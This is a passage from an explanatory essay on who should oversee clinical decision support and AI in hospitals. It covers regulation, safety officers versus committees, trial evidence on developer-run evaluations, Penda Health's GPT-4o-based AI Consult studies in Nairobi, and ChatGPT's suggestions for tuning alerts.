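The civil settlement also resolved claims that Practice Fusion had obtained federal certification by hiding that its software didn't meet all the requirements. For instance, users couldn't export a standard set of patient summaries. An inspector who relies on a vendor's description can certify a feature that doesn't exist, and one who relies on a hospital's description of its AI committee could make the same mistake.

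### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The warfarin rule could easily meet that condition, while software that analyzes X-rays does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The exemption relies on clinicians to use the reasons they can see for a recommendation, and it leaves hospitals responsible for much software that no regulator has examined.

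A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required suppliers of certified record systems to tell users how they had developed and tested the predictive models they supplied. An informatician could learn from this information that a sepsis model's developers had defined sepsis by billing codes, but the rule did not give the informatician power to change the definition. In December 2025 the government proposed removing the requirement.

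The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Developers must design these systems so that those people can override or stop them. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including many medical devices.

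### One name or a committee

| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays | What the experts may stop | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer at an NHS hospital | The hospital | A launch, by refusing to sign the safety case | The vendor's model |
| Safety officer at a manufacturer | The manufacturer | A release, in the same way | How a hospital uses the product |
| Michigan's committee | The health system | An endorsement, if one unit objects | The vendor's model |
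| Practice Fusion's oversight organization | The company, under an agreement with prosecutors | Any sponsored alert before its launch | Alerts without a sponsor |

None of these arrangements clearly gives an expert the power to switch off a system that is already harming patients. The case for giving a named person that power is strongest here, because delay prolongs the harm. When a drug-classification service failed at the Brigham, one heart alert produced about 3,700 unnecessary reminders a day for 19 days. If a fault like that had to wait for a monthly committee meeting, the average wait would be about two weeks, and the alert would produce more than 50,000 further reminders in that time. A person with permission to switch off the alert could do it the same day.

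The officer would sometimes pause a tool that works. The threshold formula for alerts also applies to this decision. Suppose a faulty tool does *L* units of harm a day and a sound one does *G* units of good. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the harm would be nine times the good, the officer should pause the tool once the chance of a fault passes 10 percent, long before anyone could prove a fault. Few people would pause a tool that early if they expected to be held personally responsible for every false alarm.

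The main argument against relying on one person is that they may be blamed for a system they had little means to assess. An officer who signs a safety case may have had a few hours of training, no protected time and no access to the vendor's model, but their signature is the first thing an investigator will find. Managers may be formally accountable, as Safehand insists, but they can point to the clinician who approved the product, and that clinician could lose their professional registration. A single person can also be on leave, as happened at the hospital where nobody switched on the flu vaccine reminder.

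Committees share blame and draw on more kinds of knowledge, but they can divide responsibility among so many people that nobody acts. Complaints therefore need to go to a specific person.

No study cited in the debate compares patients' outcomes under the two models, so the choice rests on these arguments, which favor dividing the powers. A named officer, with a deputy, could pause any system at once, and a committee could decide whether to restart it and which new systems to adopt. A manager who overruled the officer would have to sign a statement of the reasons, so the blame would fall on the person with final authority. The officer would also need the protection from dismissal that data protection officers have.

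Even then, an officer could only switch off a vendor's faulty model, because repairing it would still be up to the vendor. The hospital has its best chance to change that before it signs the contract, when it can require notice of every model update, a way to return to the previous version, and a deadline for fixing faults that the officer reports.

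## Whether hybrid roles improve AI systems

A hospital needs someone who knows enough to ask for such terms, and clinical informaticians are the obvious candidates. The wider case for giving them charge of AI rests on five claims, which the documented cases support unevenly:

1. Neither clinicians nor engineers alone specify these systems well. The 24 clinicians whom van der Sijs and colleagues interviewed couldn't agree on a single alert to remove, and the developer of the care-management score used cost as a stand-in for illness.
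2. People competent in both fields specify them better. Clinicians at the Brigham accepted a larger share of alerts from the system that the hospital's own pharmacists and physicians had designed than from its commercial replacement.
3. People competent in both fields find harms that others miss. At Mayo Clinic, informaticians and analysts brought together the people who could explain a surge in isolation alerts.
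4. They can act on what they find. A Clinical Safety Officer in England can delay a launch by refusing to sign the safety case.
5. The advantage carries over from rules to learned and generative systems. This claim has the weakest support, since researchers, and not a hospital's own informaticians, did the best-known audits of learned models.

If all five claims are true, people in hybrid roles make deployed AI better specified and better overseen. The first four could be true of alerts without settling whether these roles improve AI.

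### Developers who test their own systems

Individual cases can't show how often hybrid expertise helps. Researchers have run well over a hundred controlled trials of clinical decision support, but these generally compare using the software with not using it. A trial that kept the software the same and varied who looked after it would be more useful. The nearest substitute is to compare trials run by a system's developers with trials run by other people.

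*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 trials from 1973 to 2004 and counted a system as successful if it significantly improved at least half of the outcomes measured. By that standard, systems improved clinicians' performance in 51 of the 69 trials that their developers ran (74 percent) and in 5 of the 18 that other researchers ran (28 percent).

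*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in 162 randomized trials, after adjusting for several features of the software. The odds of success were 4.35 times as high when developers evaluated their own systems, which would raise a 40 percent chance of success to 74 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.66 to 11.44. It also isn't fully independent of the earlier result, because the two reviews share three researchers and probably many trials.

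An advocate of hybrid roles could argue that developers succeed because they understand both the system and the site where they install it. Garg and colleagues suggest that developers may create software that is easier to use, offer better training and support, and tailor the system to the site. But they also list biased assessment of outcomes and selective publication as possible explanations, so the developers' success may only reflect favorable evaluation of their own work.

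Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. When Garg and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each trial, the odds ratio barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.6. But that adjustment couldn't account for unpublished trials. If developers' trials really succeeded only 28 percent of the time, like the independent trials, developers would have needed about 184 trials to produce 51 successes. About 115 failures would then have gone unpublished, which seems unlikely because the whole review contains fewer trials than that. But 18 independent trials are too few to rule out a true success rate of 50 percent, and in that case 33 unpublished failures would be enough to explain the difference.

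A more basic problem with the comparison is that the evaluator and the local expertise tend to change together. When developers run a trial, the people who understand the system are usually on site. Independent researchers are more likely to test it somewhere else, without those people. To separate the effect of the evaluator from that of local expertise, independent researchers would have to test systems at hospitals where the developers still work. Even then, the result would only show the effect of having developers on site, and some developers are programmers with no clinical training.

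Both explanations are probably partly right. The trial results are consistent with local expertise helping, but they would be much the same if some of the advantage came from optimistic evaluation.

### What experience in informatics adds

Much of the early evidence came from unusual institutions. In 2006, Basit Chaudhry and colleagues reviewed 257 studies of health information technology and found that about a quarter came from four academic institutions that had built their own systems. One hospital in Indianapolis, with a system dating from the 1970s, supplied 16 of the trials that Roshanov and colleagues analyzed. Roshanov and colleagues expected nearly all the systems that clinicians would use to be commercial products, but only 21 percent of the systems in those trials were.

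Hospitals like the one in Indianapolis had informaticians, programmers and researchers who had worked on the same software for decades. If the hospitals' results depended on those people, a hospital that buys a similar product without hiring similar staff should expect less from it.

Kwan, Lo and colleagues tested this idea indirectly in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (2020). Their group's 2010 review had found significantly larger improvements at institutions with long experience in clinical informatics. When they repeated the analysis with many more trials, they found no link between the size of the improvement and particular institutions or mature home-built systems.

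This is the strongest comparative evidence against the claim that hybrid expertise improves specifications, but it is far from decisive. An institution's reputation is only a rough guide to who worked on a given alert. Expertise may also have spread. Commercial record systems appeared in 6 percent of the trials published before 2009 and 42 percent of those published since, and many of the hospitals that bought them probably hired informaticians too. The 2010 finding may instead have been due to chance, which Roshanov and colleagues warn is a risk when reviewers test many features on a small number of trials.

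Kwan and colleagues also found that decision support has a small effect, which limits how much good any informatician can do by improving it. Across 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical control group, 39 percent received that care, so even with decision support most patients did not. In the 30 trials that reported the share of patients reaching a clinical goal, such as controlled blood pressure, the median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points.

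Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported improvements of at least 10 points, and one reported 62. Kwan and colleagues couldn't explain most of this variation. Only 19 of the 129 trials in their review mentioned alert fatigue in their design, so differences in how well the systems were built and tuned could account for some of it. An editorial summarized in SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* instead attributes the variation to the difficulty of developing good decision support inside commercial record systems.

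None of these reviews isolates the informatician's contribution. Roshanov and colleagues studied what made systems succeed but could not assess leadership, institutional support or how much training users received. Comparing hospitals that have a chief medical information officer with hospitals that don't wouldn't isolate it either, because those with one are probably larger and richer and have better software. A hospital chain that couldn't afford to hire informaticians everywhere at once could randomly choose which hospitals got them first, then compare how long faults lasted and how many recommended tests patients missed at hospitals with and without them.

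Trials are also badly suited to measuring the effect of maintenance. The fault in the Brigham's amiodarone reminder had no effect for a year after the drug code changed, so the reminder would have worked throughout a one-year trial that started on the day of the change. A short trial will therefore miss whatever informaticians contribute by catching such faults.

### A language model in Nairobi

The best evidence about generative AI comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then intern for a year.

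Penda had used decision support for years before it tried a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it added reminders based on decision trees to its record system, and within 12 months adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent, the national baseline, to more than 90 percent. Penda was also working on quality in other ways, so the reminders can't account for all of the improvement. They covered only some common conditions and didn't address many errors. In 2024 Penda introduced a button that let clinicians ask a language model for feedback, but they used it in only about 60 percent of visits.

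In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, which sends the visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means the model has found no problem. Yellow marks advice the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a box the clinician must acknowledge, though the clinician still makes every decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda's staff turned a general-purpose model into a tool for these clinics. The prompt told the model about local diseases, Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures, with examples of what should count as red, yellow or green. Staff then found and fixed a series of problems:

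- They first planned to run the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.
- Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. The requests were medically reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed the clinics' work too much, so staff relaxed the threshold. They kept missing vital signs as a red alert.
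- Acknowledging one red alert could make the model check an unfinished section and produce another.
- Clinicians waited after each section in case a warning was coming, so staff added the green tick.
- The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work, then rewrote the code so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average.

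Relaxing the threshold required clinical judgment, and speeding up the software required programming. Deciding when to run the model required both, because someone had to know when a clinician commits to a plan and which event in the software comes just before that moment.

Penda's staff could also make these changes themselves. They set the thresholds by editing a prompt, and the design let them replace GPT-4o with another model. The Brigham had much less control over Epic, which could not reproduce the hospital's old alert tiers.

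Penda is an imperfect example of a hybrid role, however. According to OpenAI, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw early what language models could add to decision support. But a clinical quality team, an IT team and the supplier of the record system shared the work. Their experience supports combining clinical and technical knowledge, though not necessarily in one person.

### Promoting the tool

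During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians without it. For the second group, the software recorded alerts but didn't display them. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and began to promote the tool. They recruited respected clinicians at each clinic as champions, coached people individually and used real cases in training sessions. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so staff coached them to write during the visit. Each clinician also learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent in the other group.

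The study covered 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the AI group:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after promotion began |
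|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. For treatment, the later figure implies errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it.

GPT-4o was the default model throughout, so the larger effect in the second period was probably due in part to people's actions. But staff were improving the prompts, thresholds and speed during the first month while clinicians were getting used to the tool, and promotion then began in addition to those changes. Chance could also have contributed, since by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, it would produce a difference that large in treatment errors about 7 percent of the time. The reduction in testing errors was slightly smaller in the second period.

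The randomized comparison can't separate the effect of the staff's work from that of the model either, because one group received the model, the tuning and the coaching while the other received none of them. Penda would have needed at least one more group that had the same model without the tuning and coaching. If that group had made nearly as few errors as the clinicians with the full program, the tuning and coaching would have added little.

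The raters also judged the notes rather than the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, and their managers were tracking how often they cleared red alerts. A clinician might clear an alert by examining the patient again or just by recording something already done. Either would improve the note, but only examining the patient again would change the care. Unresolved alerts are a proxy for the quality of care, and the coaching may have taught clinicians to clear alerts without improving care.

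One infant's death shows how much can depend on the work around a model. During the first month, the infant was brought with fever, vomiting and low oxygen to a clinic where the clinician had the tool. The model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But the software wasn't yet displaying red alerts reliably, a problem a better model would not have solved. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the alerts.

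### The follow-up trial

OpenAI funded the 2025 study and took part in the analysis, and Penda's staff had developed the tool, so this study is also open to the suspicion that developers rate their own work too favorably. A second trial had more outside involvement, though Korom and two other Penda staff members co-wrote the paper. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days.

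Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The adjustment matters because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent in the control group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted figure.

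Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is roughly enough to detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. Agweyu and colleagues analyzed 9,347 patients, so they could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

The second trial confirmed the improvement in notes. Reviewers were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. It is less clear whether treatment improved. Among patients with a fever, clinicians made the right decision about whether to give antibiotics for 42 percent in the AI group and 46 percent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did about equally well in treating high blood pressure and avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

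An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases. So clinicians often didn't act on all of the advice, even when it was good. Persuading them to do so is part of an informatician's job, but the trial did not test who does it best.

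### ChatGPT as an informatician

AI might also replace the people who tune it. Liu, Wright and colleagues tested a small part of that idea in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), using seven alerts that informaticians had reviewed for Vanderbilt's Clickbusters program. They gave ChatGPT a summary of each alert's logic and asked whether to add any exclusions. For some alerts, they also asked for missing drugs or diagnoses. Four physicians and a pharmacist, all trained in informatics, then rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from the original reviewers without knowing the source of each.

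On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated ChatGPT's suggestions 2.7 on average for usefulness and the informaticians' suggestions 3.5. They also rated whether they would accept each suggestion without editing it, and the averages were 1.8 for ChatGPT and 2.8 for the informaticians. The 20 highest-rated suggestions included nine from ChatGPT, a quarter of its total, and 11 from the informaticians, 38 percent of theirs.

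ChatGPT did best on tasks that needed only general medical knowledge, such as listing treatments that weaken the immune system. It also invented a drug called "etanerfigut". The highest-rated suggestion came from an informatician, who had noticed that an anesthesia alert should also reach fellows (doctors in specialist training). Medical knowledge alone would not have been enough to make that suggestion.

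One of ChatGPT's best-rated suggestions could have been dangerous. For an alert that warns against giving live vaccines to people with weakened immune systems, ChatGPT suggested excluding patients receiving chemotherapy or radiation. Taken literally, this would turn off the alert for some of the patients who most need it, and software that applied the suggestion automatically might have done so. The experts rated it 4.5 for usefulness, probably because they understood it as excluding those patients from the vaccine. An informatician had proposed the safe version, which was to add active chemotherapy to the conditions that trigger the alert.

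These ratings are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current models. It also had only a summary of the alert logic, while the informaticians had studied how the alerts performed and discussed them with users. But the experts only rated the suggestions, so the ratings don't show whether any of them would have helped patients.

The 2025 Penda study tested newer models on evaluating care, another part of the job. Korom and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 the same instructions as the physicians who rated the notes. On a five-point scale, GPT-4.1's ratings of the history and examination were within one point of a physician's 87 percent of the time, while two physicians' ratings were that close 78 percent of the time. A model can therefore review far more notes than any hospital could pay physicians to read.

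However, AI Consult appeared to reduce treatment errors more when the two models rated the notes (21.5 and 19.1 percent) than when physicians did (12.7 percent). Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfied a language model. A hospital that uses one model to grade the effects of another could overestimate the benefit in the same way, so it should have physicians rate a sample of the notes as well.

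An AI agent with access to alert counts, override comments and a test copy of the record system could probably do much more than ChatGPT did in 2023. It could look for outdated drug codes every night, draft corrections and test them on old records. Such an agent could greatly reduce the number of people a hospital needs for routine tuning, but neither Liu and colleagues nor the Penda researchers tested one.

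An agent would have more trouble with facts that nobody has written down, such as the Mayo Clinic nurses' belief that isolation rules were somebody else's job. It could ask the nurses, but they might be less frank with software that reports to their managers. A hospital would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed infection, and who is responsible for switching off a system. The case for replacing informaticians is therefore much stronger for technical work than for decisions that require authority.

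### Verdicts on the five claims

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clinicians nor engineers alone specify these systems well | Supported | Both groups have made well-documented mistakes in several countries, although nobody knows how often |
| People competent in both fields specify them better | Partly supported | Developers' trials succeed more often, but biased evaluation could explain some of that, and the link with experience in informatics disappeared in the larger review |
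| They find harms that others miss | Partly supported | Informaticians have explained many faults, but users, researchers or luck often revealed them first |
| They can act on what they find | Partly supported | Penda's staff could rewrite their tool's instructions, while many hospitals depend on a committee or a vendor |
| The advantage carries over to learned and generative systems | Untested | Neither Penda study compared the same model with and without the local staff's work |
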